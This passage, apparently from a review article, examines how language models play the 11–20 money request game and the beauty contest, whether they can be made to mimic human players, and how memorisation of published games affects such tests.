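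The other two models did react. In the cycle version, Claude 3 Sonnet moved partway from 20 to 19. GPT-3.5's average barely changed, but its requests shifted towards 12. In the costless version, both models almost always chose 19.

Gao and colleagues count this last change as unlike human behaviour because they describe people's choices in the costless version as not significantly different from those in the basic one. Arad and Rubinstein's data contradict this. In their experiments, 12 percent of students chose 19 in the basic version and 40 percent chose it in the costless one. The two models therefore moved in the same direction as the students, though much further.

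Against the students, always requesting 19 earns less than always requesting 17 in the basic version. In the cycle version, so many students chose 19 that requesting 18 would earn an average of 27.4 shekels, compared with 21.6 for 19. In the costless version, 18 would average 25.0 shekels and 19 would average 20.0. GPT-4 stayed at level 1 (19) in both variants, although level 2 (18) would have earned the most.

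The answer format may have held the models back. In the sample answers that Gao and colleagues published, the number comes before the reason, so a standard model that follows this order gives its number before it writes out any reasoning. However, when the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, GPT-4 still answered 19.

### Standard and reasoning models in the beauty contest

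Kader and Lee tested whether training a model to reason makes it a better strategist. They compared three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking).

They ran a basic version of the beauty contest, with eleven players and a fraction of two thirds, and five other versions that each changed one feature. Before collecting data, they asked each comprehension question 25 times. All six models correctly answered the questions about the beauty contest, including ones that gave the opponents' numbers and asked for a best response. High guesses are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the rules.

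Kader and Lee estimated each model's depth of reasoning by fitting a mix of levels to its 100 answers, much as Liu and colleagues did in *CHBench*. They assumed that a level-0 player picks any whole number from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and that a higher-level player picks the guess for its level plus or minus a small random error.

The table gives the average number of steps under the cognitive hierarchy model. In the last column, the target is two thirds of the median guess instead of the average.

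| Player | Basic | Fraction ½ | Fraction 4/3 | Two players | Number of players not given | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
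| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 3.01 | 2.46 |

These steps are smaller than the levels of the level-k model. When the average is 4.42 steps, a player who takes four steps guesses about 16, just short of level 3. When the average is 2.39, as it is for GPT-4, a player who takes two steps guesses about 25.5. A guess of 25.5 would have been close to ideal against Nagel's students, while 16 would have been too low.

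In the basic version, the reasoning models averaged 3.6 steps and the standard models 2.0, but the two groups overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, took more steps than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in the basic version. In the median version, it took more steps than two of the three reasoning models. The difference is clearer within each company, where the reasoning model took more steps than the standard one in almost every version. The exceptions were ties at zero and the median version for the two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 is also newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its reasoning training may not be the only reason for the difference between them.

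Some of the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4 in the basic version runs from 0.00 to 4.23 steps.

The results also changed a lot when Kader and Lee left out the number of players. GPT-4 fell from 2.39 steps to 0.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.00 to 2.15. Leaving out the number should hardly affect a best guess, since a player's own number matters little in a group of eleven or more, and the prompt kept the same worked examples with eleven participants.

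Every model did badly when the fraction was four thirds, and only o1-preview scored above zero. In this version, each step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7 to 88.9 and finally to 100, the equilibrium. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in training where the numbers go down. They didn't test this, and people also score low, which is a reason to doubt it. The estimate for Nagel's students in this version is only 0.36 steps, and in a 1998 experiment by the economists Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, the estimate was zero for a fraction of 1.3. The low scores may partly reflect how the statistical model handles fractions above 1.

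Models differed most in the two-player beauty contest, where 0 is the fully rational choice because it can't lose to any number. In Kader and Lee's experiment, o1-preview chose 0 almost every time. Their other models mostly didn't, although all of them had correctly answered a question about the best response to a single opponent who picks 20. GPT-4o and the other models in Trencsenyi and colleagues' experiment never chose 0.

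Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models often reason more deeply than people, while standard models consistently do worse. The claim about standard models doesn't fit their results for the basic version of the beauty contest game. When they compared raw guesses, GPT-4, a standard model, guessed lower overall than Nagel's students, as did all three reasoning models.

The human figures also come from different experiments, so comparing them across columns is risky. The figures for the median version come from *If You Could Read My Mind* (2022) by Henning Hermes and Daniel Schunk, a paper about children playing the beauty contest game.

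### Learning over ten rounds

Standard models improved considerably when Kader and Lee repeated the game. With a fraction of two thirds, every model's guesses fell over ten rounds, ending near 15 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and close to 0 for the others. With a fraction of four thirds, guesses rose, and again only Gemini failed to reach the equilibrium. The reasoning models generally reached it sooner, and o1-preview started closest to it.

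Kader and Lee see this as evidence that feedback helps models refine their strategic understanding. But simple adjustment to earlier rounds also fits the results, as it did for Nagel's subjects. If all the copies start at 50 and then repeat the last target, their guesses fall to 1.3 by the tenth round. With a fraction of four thirds, they reach the upper limit of 100 in the fourth round. Copying the last target therefore produces both the convergence and its greater speed in the upward version, without any reasoning about other players.

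This doesn't explain why reasoning models converged faster. They may have chosen numbers below the last target because they predicted that the other copies would adjust too, as many of Nagel's subjects seem to have done.

### A less familiar guessing game

Kader and Lee's third game separates the models more clearly. It is a two-player guessing game that Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford introduced in 2006. Each player has their own permitted range and multiplier, and earns more points, up to 300, the closer their guess is to their multiplier times the other player's guess. Unlike in the beauty contest, there is only one best response to any given guess by the other player.

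Suppose player 1 may choose from 100 to 900 and has a multiplier of 0.5, while player 2 may choose from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 1.5. The level-0 guesses are the midpoints, 500 and 300. At level 1, player 1 guesses half of 300, or 150. Player 2's target is 1.5 times 500, or 750, but the highest guess allowed is 500. At level 2, player 1 guesses half of that 500, or 250. Player 1's guesses at the next levels are 112.5, then 187.5, and finally the equilibrium of 100. Because the guesses go up and down, a player can't reach a high level just by preferring low numbers.

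GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered almost every best-response question about this game incorrectly, so Kader and Lee left them out. The models couldn't calculate the right answer even when they knew the opponent's guess and didn't have to predict it.

The other four models played 16 versions in a row without feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.69 steps, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 1.51, Claude Sonnet 4 1.94 and o1-preview 2.84. The 88 people in the original experiment averaged 1.78. o1-preview chose the equilibrium more often than people did in 12 of the 16 versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 3.

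The 11–20 results are better evidence for the value of reasoning training than the beauty contest results, partly because researchers have published less about the 11–20 game, so the answers are less likely to be in the models' training data. But only o1-preview was clearly above the human average, and even its confidence interval overlaps with the human one.

### Do reasoning models go deeper in the 11–20 game?

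Training a model to reason made much less difference in the 11–20 game. The table gives Kader and Lee's estimates of the average number of steps under the cognitive hierarchy model.

| Player | 11–20, basic version | 11–20, costless version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0.00 | 1.64 |
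| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Tel Aviv students | 3.14 | 2.45 |

In the basic 11–20 game, o1-preview was only 0.3 steps ahead of GPT-4, compared with 2 steps in the basic beauty contest. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored zero. All the models scored well below the students.

In the level-k fit, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned at least as deeply as the students, and it was the only language model to do so. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy fits differ because many of its requests were at a low level and a separate group was at a high one. The level-k model can assign any share to each level, so it can capture both groups. The cognitive hierarchy model fits all the requests with a single Poisson distribution, which has only one peak, and the best fit here had a low average.

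The two fits to the same answers also give opposite results for how the costless version changed this language model's reasoning. Its reasoning became shallower under the level-k model, with most requests at level 1, but deeper under the cognitive hierarchy model, rising from 1.00 to 1.89 steps.

Claude Sonnet 4's score of zero is hard to interpret too. Its requests in the basic version were lower overall than the students', which would normally count as deeper reasoning. But Kader and Lee classified many of them as random, because their fit includes no level beyond 4 and they treat requests of 15 or less as random choices. This is sensible for people, since the Tel Aviv students who chose such low numbers mostly said they were guessing. However, a language model that worked out the equilibrium and chose numbers with those probabilities would request 15 a quarter of the time, and Kader and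 Lee's method would classify those requests as random. The estimates alone can't show whether Claude Sonnet 4 was choosing carelessly or trying to randomise.

Kader and Lee judged the choices of o1-preview and both Claude models more strategic in the costless version than in the basic one, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average stayed at zero steps. They had expected an increase because undercutting by several steps no longer costs extra. The result suggests that the cost of each step discouraged some models from undercutting further in the basic version. The students' average, however, fell from 3.14 steps to 2.45, so the models that responded most sensibly to the new payoffs also responded least like people.

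### Why the results differ

Differences between experiments aren't all due to newer models. Zhang and colleagues and Kader and Lee both tested versions of GPT-4 on the beauty contest. Its guesses were close to level 0 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used a fraction of 0.8 and five players, and between levels 1 and 2 in Kader and Lee's, which used two thirds and eleven players. Such details matter, since Kader and Lee found that changing the fraction to one half was enough to reduce GPT-4's score from 2.39 steps to 0.56.

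Their prompts also gave more help. In one worked example for the basic version, the participants' average is 50 and the target is 33.3. This is the first step of level-k reasoning, so a model can reach level 1 just by repeating the example.

The studies also gave the models different information about their opponents. Gao and colleagues mentioned only "another player". Kader and Lee's prompts described the other participants as human, even in the repeated game, where they were copies of the same model. A model that treats its opponents as human has good reason not to guess too low, since most people don't guess very low. Its measured depth then depends partly on how well it predicts human behaviour.

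The studies also score depth differently. Zhang and colleagues and Trencsenyi and colleagues calculated depth from the average guess, which isn't the same as the average depth. For example, if half of a model's guesses are 50 (level 0) and half are 22.2 (level 2), its average depth is 1, but its average guess, 36.1, converts to level 0.8. Kader and Lee's fits avoid this problem by using every answer separately, but they depend on assumptions about which types of player exist and how their errors are distributed.

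The results for GPT-4 in the 11–20 game agree much better. Gao and colleagues used the original wording and got 19, the level-1 request, every time. Kader and Lee used a longer prompt and got an average of 0.91 steps, which is also close to level 1. GPT-4o also seems to have requested 19 in every run, since Gao and colleagues report the same divergence from the students for both models.

The same models often reason further in the beauty contest than in the 11–20 game, even though the 11–20 game has simpler rules and easier arithmetic. They may know the beauty contest from their training data. Another possible reason is that 19 is a fairly safe request in the 11–20 game, and each further step gives up a guaranteed shekel. Results from the costless version, where further steps don't reduce the guaranteed payment, support the second explanation for some of the reasoning models, but not for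 GPT-4, which still requested 19.

None of these experiments tested a model newer than Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, so they don't show how 2026 models play the original games. Zhang and Sarkar have tested four 2026 models, but on games they redesigned.

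## Can a model be made to answer as people do?

When given only the rules of the 11–20 game, none of the eight models Gao and colleagues tested produced the mix of requests that people make. Researchers who want to use models as stand-ins for people have therefore tried to change the answers with better instructions, examples of human choices or further training. Some of these methods bring a model's requests close to those of the Tel Aviv students. It is harder to establish whether the match carries over to a game that has no human data yet.

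### What researchers hope to gain

Simulated subjects cost little and answer immediately. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists more ambitious hopes, such as collecting data on elites and small minorities, using very long questionnaires without respondent fatigue, and simulating people from the past. Some researchers propose a more limited use, "simulate-then-validate", in which simulations help researchers choose which hypotheses to test on people. Inaccurate simulations do less harm there because a human experiment follows, but they could still lead researchers to drop a hypothesis that an experiment would have supported.

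How closely a model must match people depends on the research question. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) replaced the participants in an experiment with unmodified models and kept the design and statistics the same. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. Getting the direction right may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether an effect exists, but the 11–20 game also requires accurate proportions, because the best request depends on how many people choose each number.

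### Instructions, roles and personas

Gao and colleagues began by adding a sentence to the prompt. In one version they asked the model to think step by step, in another they told it to take a deep breath first, and in a third they made an emotional appeal ("This is very important to my career"). The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answers and the Tel Aviv students' answers for these and other methods, with lower values meaning a closer match.

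| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.503 | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.394 |
| Step by step | 0.502 | 0.400 | 0.502 | 0.399 |
| Deep breath | 0.503 | 0.428 | 0.409 | 0.185 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.503 | 0.433 | 0.424 | 0.224 |
| Three examples (18, 19, 20) | 0.392 | 0.223 | 0.212 | 0.188 |
| Three examples (11, 12, 13) | 0.484 | 0.578 | 0.488 | 0.362 |
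| Retrieval of the original paper | 0.128 | 0.204 | not run | not run |
| Fine-tuning | 0.015 (GPT-4o) | 0.030 | not run | not run |

The added sentences had almost no effect on GPT-4. The one about taking a deep breath cut Llama 3 8B's divergence by about half, but that was still higher than the 0.137 for a program that picks numbers at random.

Telling GPT-3.5 that it was a human player increased the distance between its answers and people's from 0.417 to 0.528. Telling it that it was a rational player increased the distance to 0.535. Neither role changed GPT-4's answers, but when Gao and colleagues translated the rules into Chinese, it almost always requested 20 instead of 19.

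Gao and colleagues also tried personas, descriptions of a person that the model is supposed to answer as. Each persona gave the gender, age, race, employment, marital status, income, education and religion of one of the 143 American participants they had recruited on Prolific. If such traits determined how people play, and the model knew how, its answers should have varied as much as the participants' did. The personas made the answers neither more varied nor closer to people's, a result the researchers show in a chart without giving a divergence.

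Personas have worked better in other settings. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites work in which models given demographic descriptions reproduced the responses of subgroups of people. A person's religion or income may predict their political opinions much better than it predicts whether they will request 17 or 18 shekels.

### Worked examples

In few-shot prompting, the researcher puts a few sample answers in the prompt. Gao and colleagues tested two sets of three answers, each giving a number and the reasoning behind it. The first set used 18, 19 and 20, which together made up 48 percent of the students' choices, and the second used 11, 12 and 13, which made up only 7 percent. The first set moved most models' answers closer to the students', while the second moved several models' answers further away.

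Gao and colleagues conclude that the models mostly copied the examples. They compare this to a demand effect, in which human subjects work out what the experimenter wants and provide it. But some of the averages they report are outside the range of the examples. After seeing 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 requested 14 in every run. After seeing 18, 19 and 20, Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1 and GPT-4 averaged 12.5. These models may have continued the sequence or the line of reasoning instead of copying the examples. Either way, the researcher's choice of examples had a large effect on the results.

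### Retrieval and fine-tuning

In retrieval-augmented generation, software picks out relevant passages from a document and gives them to a model as it answers. Gao and colleagues supplied Arad and Rubinstein's article, including the students' results. GPT-4's divergence fell to 0.128, still only slightly better than random choice. Its requests averaged 18.5, compared with 17.1 for the students.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, which changes the model itself and not just its prompt. Gao and colleagues made 108 training examples with the same mix of numbers as the 108 students' choices. They didn't have a written reason for every choice, so they reconstructed the reasons from the descriptions in the article. Examples that chose 11 to 16 often gave guessing as the reason, while those that chose 17 to 20 usually gave a more detailed argument. Fine-tuning wasn't available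 for GPT-4, so they used the newer GPT-4o.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o reached a divergence of 0.015 (p = 0.34). Fine-tuning was the only method that produced answers the permutation test could not distinguish from the students'.

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 108 numbers chosen by people, then compared its answers with the same 108 numbers. The match shows that the model fitted the data, but not that it had learned how people play. A program that drew one of those numbers at random each time would do just as well without using any information about the game. To test whether the model generalises, a researcher has to change the game in a way that changes people's choices and see whether the model's answers change too.

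Arad and Rubinstein's two variants would make a suitable test. If the fine-tuned model simply repeated the students' answers from the basic version, its divergence, calculated from the published percentages, would rise from 0 to about 0.13 in both the cycle and the costless version, where students moved towards 19. Gao and colleagues don't report such a test, and they say their result gives no indication of how GPT-4o would do in new situations.

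Even the match in the basic version may not be stable. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2024, the fine-tuned model's average request rose from 17.4 to 17.9. The divergence between its two sets of answers was 0.06, four times the divergence between its first set and the students' answers. They also note that fine-tuning needs plenty of good human data, while a shortage of such data is one of the main reasons for wanting a surrogate.

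### Centaur

Training a model on many experiments might keep it from learning only one. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on a large collection of human choices from psychological experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) quotes their aim as a "computational model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain", which they see as a key step towards a unified theory of cognition.

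In the 11–20 game, Gao and colleagues found that Centaur's answers varied but diverged from the students' by 0.201. This was a closer match than any standard model achieved with the rules alone, but a worse one than random choice. The numbers Centaur chose in more than 10 percent of runs were 20, 19, 18 and 11. These include 11, which 4 percent of students chose, but not 17, the students' favourite. Some of the reasons it gave for these choices contradicted the rules, such as that 19 would win the bonus against 18.

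*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a similar weakness outside economics. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model on a task from its training data, in which people choose between exploring new options and using familiar ones. It did worse than the specialised model on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. In this test, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

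The evidence in Centaur's favour comes mainly from its developers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), though critical of the model, reports one of the developers' stronger results. In the two-step task, some people plan ahead using what they know about how one choice leads to another, while others repeat whatever was rewarded before. When Centaur did the task, it reproduced both groups, and the people in between, in similar proportions. Other models lack this kind of variety in the 11–20 game.

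Critics also dispute what such a success would mean. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur performs only one task, completing a story about a person in an experiment, however much the experiments differ. It accepts that Centaur may keep getting better at predicting how people behave in experiments. For a researcher who only needs a stand-in for human participants, the objection about mechanisms therefore matters less than the failures on new tasks.

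### Agents built from a theory

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026; first posted in August 2025) is the most substantial reply to Gao and colleagues' pessimism. Manning and Horton tell GPT-4o how far to reason, rather than giving it a particular identity. Most of their ten prompts describe a range of levels, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker". The prompts also explain what a level is and tell the model that it is a human being with human biases.

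Manning and Horton ran each prompt 100 times on the basic 11–20 game, asking GPT-4o to reason about the game first and then choose. This gave them ten distributions of requests, Q₁ to Q₁₀. They then looked for the weights w₁ to w₁₀ that bring the mixture

w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w₁₀Q₁₀

as close as possible to the Tel Aviv students' choices, where the weights can't be negative and have to add up to 1. The prompt for levels 1 to 3 received 47 percent of the weight, and a prompt for levels 0 to 5 received 34 percent. Another 11 percent went to a prompt that picks at random among lower numbers. The resulting population of simulated players, which Manning and Horton call agents, contains each prompt in these proportions.

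They measure the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of people who chose x and Q(x) the share of agents who did. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it has no upper limit, and it penalises a model heavily for almost never choosing a number that people do choose. The values therefore can't be compared with those of Gao and colleagues. Unmodified GPT-4o requested 19 in 87 percent of runs and scored 2.7, while the agents scored 0.3.

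So far this is also a fit to data, so Manning and Horton kept the weights fixed and changed the game. In the costless version, the agents scored 0.15 and unmodified GPT-4o scored 0.93. In the cycle version, the scores were 0.28 and 0.95.

They also built three sets of agents that they expected to fail. One set consisted of historical figures, with Julius Caesar receiving 89 percent of the weight, and another of Myers–Briggs personality types. Neither fitted even the basic game well. In the third set, each agent was told always to pick one particular number. This set matched the students perfectly in the basic version but did worse than unmodified GPT-4o in both variants, because its answers couldn't change. The comparison with GPT-4o depends on the measure, however. By the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower scores mean a closer match, repeating the basic results would score about 0.13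 in the variants, and always requesting 19 would score 0.23 or more.

### Tests on new games

Manning and Horton then ran two experiments with new games. They registered their plans in advance and had the agents play before the people did. In the first experiment, 955 participants from Prolific each played one of four games. Three were versions of the 11–20 game with numbers from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 10 points, and the fourth used numbers from 1 to 7. The agents' error was 53 to 73 percent lower than unmodified GPT-4o's.

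In two of the four games, the agents also predicted the participants' choices better than the Tel Aviv students' choices did. The students' choices are a weaker standard here than they may seem, because the new participants came from a different population and their smaller bonus made each step down cost relatively more. But a researcher planning a new study often has nothing better to predict from than old human data.

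For a second, much larger experiment, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the permitted numbers, the guaranteed payment, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In some games, a player wins by choosing exactly three more than the opponent. In others, both players win if they choose the same number or if their numbers have an even sum. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, or about three people per game. The agents still had the weights from the Tel Aviv data.

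Each game had too few players to estimate the full distribution of human choices, so Manning and Horton measured how much probability each method had given to the choices people made, and averaged over the games. They mixed 20 percent random choice into the predictions of the agents, unmodified GPT-4o and the equilibrium to keep a single surprising choice from ruining a method's score. The second column below gives the agents' advantage as a ratio. The third, calculated from the second, gives the advantage of treating every permitted number as equally likely.

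| Compared with | Agents' advantage | Advantage of equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | 1.54 | 1.26 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model (τ = 1.5) | 1.48 | 1.21 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.22 | 1 |

The agents predicted participants' choices better than all four alternatives did, by margins far too large to be due to chance. They did better than unmodified GPT-4o in 72 percent of the games, the cognitive hierarchy model in 64 percent and the equilibrium in 62 percent. About a quarter of the participants chose the agents' top prediction, and 53 percent chose one of the top three.

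But the three more sophisticated alternatives all did worse than equal probabilities, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. The score penalizes confident mistakes, and equilibrium play and GPT-4o often concentrate on very few numbers. The agents' advantage of 1.22 over equal probabilities is more informative, and it is real but modest. The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model, which Manning and Horton added after posting their first version, also isn't quite fair. The agents' weights came from people who had played a related game, while the value of τ came from the general literature. Manning and Horton acknowledge that another value of τ might have done better.

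### How far this answers Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues published their work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025. The journal doesn't seem to have published a letter or formal reply since, so Manning and Horton's paper is the closest thing to one.

Like Gao and colleagues, Manning and Horton find that unmodified GPT-4o mostly requests 19. They conclude that today's models aren't reliable enough to simulate people without further work. They think Gao and colleagues' personas failed because demographic traits don't give a model a procedure to follow in a strategic game or produce different kinds of reasoning. Manning and Horton go too far in suggesting that the models still mostly requested 19 after fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned GPT-4o came close to matching the students' whole distribution of requests.

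In their experiments, the same agents made useful predictions for hundreds of games with different numbers, payments and aims, including games that reward cooperation. This answers the objection that a model adjusted to human data can only repeat that data. An appendix reports similar improvements with agents built from a theory of social preferences in games about sharing money.

The method still needs human data to set the weights and a theory that suits the new situation. For the 11–20 game, economists had already worked out that people differ mainly in how many steps of reasoning they take. The agents differ from one another because of this theory and the weights, while GPT-4o applies instructions such as "levels 1 to 3" to unfamiliar rules. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4o thinks about opponents as people do. The random sampling supports conclusions only about the 883,320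 games, and all the simulations used one model. Manning and Horton have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company behind the simulation software, although registering the experiments in advance limits how far this could have affected the results.

### The dispute in other experiments

Researchers also disagree about whether models can be surrogates for people in other games. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) state the favourable view in their title, *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* divides the literature into studies where models resemble people in aggregate and studies where more capable models become more deterministic. If the second group is right, newer models could be worse surrogates than older ones unless researchers add variety to the answers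 themselves.

Studies commonly find that models' answers vary less than people's. According to the review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), human answers usually form several distinct peaks, which suggests several types of people, while models' answers usually form one. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) similarly describes models' answers as falling in a narrow range around the most common human answer. It notes that personas can widen the range, but the results can depend on the exact wording.

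The choice of model also matters. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* compares how ten leading models and people divide a sum of money. In the dictator game the other player has to accept the offer, but in the ultimatum game they can reject it and leave both players with nothing, so a strategic player has reason to offer more in the ultimatum game. Only five of the ten models did so. Four of the ten were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and whether the other four were more generous than people depended on the amount at stake.

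Gao and colleagues would use models to suggest hypotheses, but not treat their answers as evidence about people. They warn that even preliminary studies with simulated data can mislead later research. Manning and Horton would allow wider use, but only within a defined family of situations in which researchers have tested the agents against a random sample of human choices.

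## Have models memorised the games, and how can a test resist that?

The fine-tuned GPT-4o matched the Tel Aviv students because Gao and colleagues had trained it on the students' choices. A model could also match them without fine-tuning if its training data included Arad and Rubinstein's article. Other memorised material could make a model look like a deep reasoner or a skilled player. Researchers have tried to detect memorisation by asking models to recite the games, and to avoid its effects by changing the games.

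### Three things a model can remember

Having memorised a game's rules gives a model little advantage, since the prompt states them. It can even hurt the model's performance when a researcher changes a rule, because the model may respond based on the memorised rules instead of the ones in the prompt.

Memorising the textbook solution has a larger effect. In the beauty contest game, a model that repeats the memorised answer 0 gets a perfect score on benchmarks that measure distance from equilibrium. In the 11–20 game, a model that copied the published equilibrium odds would request 16.75 on average, or level 3.25, compared with 2.9 for the students.

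A model may also remember how people played. In the 11–20 game, it could repeat the students' choices and look like an excellent substitute for human subjects. It could also work out from those choices that 17 earns the most against them, and so look like a level-3 reasoner. In the beauty contest game, a model that remembers the average guess of 36.7 in Nagel's experiment can take two thirds of it and answer 24, which looks like level 2. Memory can therefore also make a model's reasoning look shallower, since the same model might have answered 0 if it hadn't remembered the average.

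### Asking models to recite the rules

In August 2024, Gao and colleagues asked models to "tell me the instructions" for the "11-20 Money Request Game" and for the "2/3 Guessing Game", another name for the beauty contest game. They made each request 100 times per model and checked the answers by hand. The models gave the beauty contest rules correctly in 75 to 100 percent of cases. For the 11–20 game, only Claude 3 Sonnet ever succeeded, in 2.9 percent of cases. (This can't be an exact share of 100 answers, so the number of answers must have been slightly different.)

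Gao and colleagues conclude that models may seem human-like in classic games because they are repeating training data. The recall test makes this more plausible, but it doesn't show that the models used what they remembered. A version of GPT-4 guessed between levels 1 and 2 in Kader and Lee's beauty contest, whereas a model that repeated the textbook solution would have guessed 0.

The test can also miss a game that a model has memorised. In the test, the model must state the rules from the game's name, whereas in an experiment it is given the rules and may recognise them without the name. Gao and colleagues cite research on the "reversal curse", which found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". A model could similarly have learned what students chose in a game with these rules, yet fail to produce the rules from the name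 alone.

A model that had never seen either game would also be more likely to guess the rules of the "2/3 Guessing Game" from its name than those of the "11-20 Money Request Game". The first name includes the fraction and the fact that players guess. The second includes the permitted range, but not the bonus for asking for one less than the other player.

Finally, the test covers only the rules. To look for the other two kinds of memory, a researcher could give a model the rules without the game's name and ask for the published equilibrium and the most common human answer. The researcher could also give it the first half of the original instructions and check whether it continues them word for word. Success would be good evidence that the model had seen the material before, but failure wouldn't rule that out.

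### Why an obscure game doesn't stay obscure

Every paper that tests models on the 11–20 game makes the game better known. Gao and colleagues printed the rules in English, Spanish, German and Chinese, along with both variants, sample arguments for requesting 18, 19 and 20, and the fact that people typically request 17. They warn that their results "could shift at any time" if a model memorises the original game or their findings.

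Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the recall test with newer models, so the 2024 results are little help in judging whether a 2026 model has memorised the game. If such a model requests 17, it may reason further than GPT-4 did, or it may have been trained on text about the students in Tel Aviv. The recall test takes little effort, and Gao and colleagues recommend running it alongside every new experiment.

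Choosing a less famous game is the weakest of five defences against memorisation. The others change the game itself:

| Defence | Example | Does the published answer still work? | Is there human data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less famous game | 11–20 instead of the beauty contest | Yes | Yes |
| New wording | The beauty contest without its usual description | Yes | Yes, if the payoffs are the same |
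| New numbers | A fraction of ½ instead of ⅔ | Often | Sometimes |
| Payoffs that change the answer | A bonus for asking for two less | No | Usually not |
| A new structure | Five players in a ring | There isn't one | No |

### New wording

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the game in new wording but keeps the payoffs from a 2022 experiment with people, so the models can still be compared with humans. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The researchers never named the game or mentioned prison, and the models chose between Blue and Yellow. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player earned 4 and the other earned 0. Each trial lasted 100 rounds.

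This prevents a model from recognising the game by its story, but the model could still recognise it by its payoffs. It also makes the comparison with people slightly less exact, because only the people's points were worth money.

Different answers to two wordings of a game don't show that a model remembered one of them, because new wording can change its choices for other reasons. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) describes everyday situations that have the structure of well-known games, with and without explicit payoffs. Adding the payoffs made 14 models choose the equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game where each player wants the other to give way. The models chose the action that was best for both players together 10.6 points less often. The numbers may have made the models more selfish by drawing attention to their own payoffs.

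### New numbers

Liu and colleagues argue that classic games can't leak into training data, because a name such as "prisoner's dilemma" covers a whole class of games with different payoffs, and behaviour can vary a lot within a class. But betrayal is the best choice in every one-round prisoner's dilemma, so one remembered answer solves them all. In the beauty contest game, the answer 0 fits any fraction below 1, and only a fraction above 1, such as four thirds, makes it a bad answer.

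Developers can also train models to handle such changes. *GIFT* (2026) describes a method that trains language models on classic games shown only as tables of payoffs. The payoffs change at random during training, but the structure and the equilibrium stay the same. A model trained this way has practised on the same game, even if it has never seen the exact numbers in a test.

Researchers can avoid known classes of game by drawing every payoff at random. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each payoff was a random whole number from −9 to 9. The model had to give the probability of each player choosing each move at equilibrium.

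To score an answer, they calculated how much the players could gain by deviating from it. Let A be the table of the first player's payoffs, and let p and q be the odds the model gives for the first and second player. The combined gain is

max(Aq) − min(pA),

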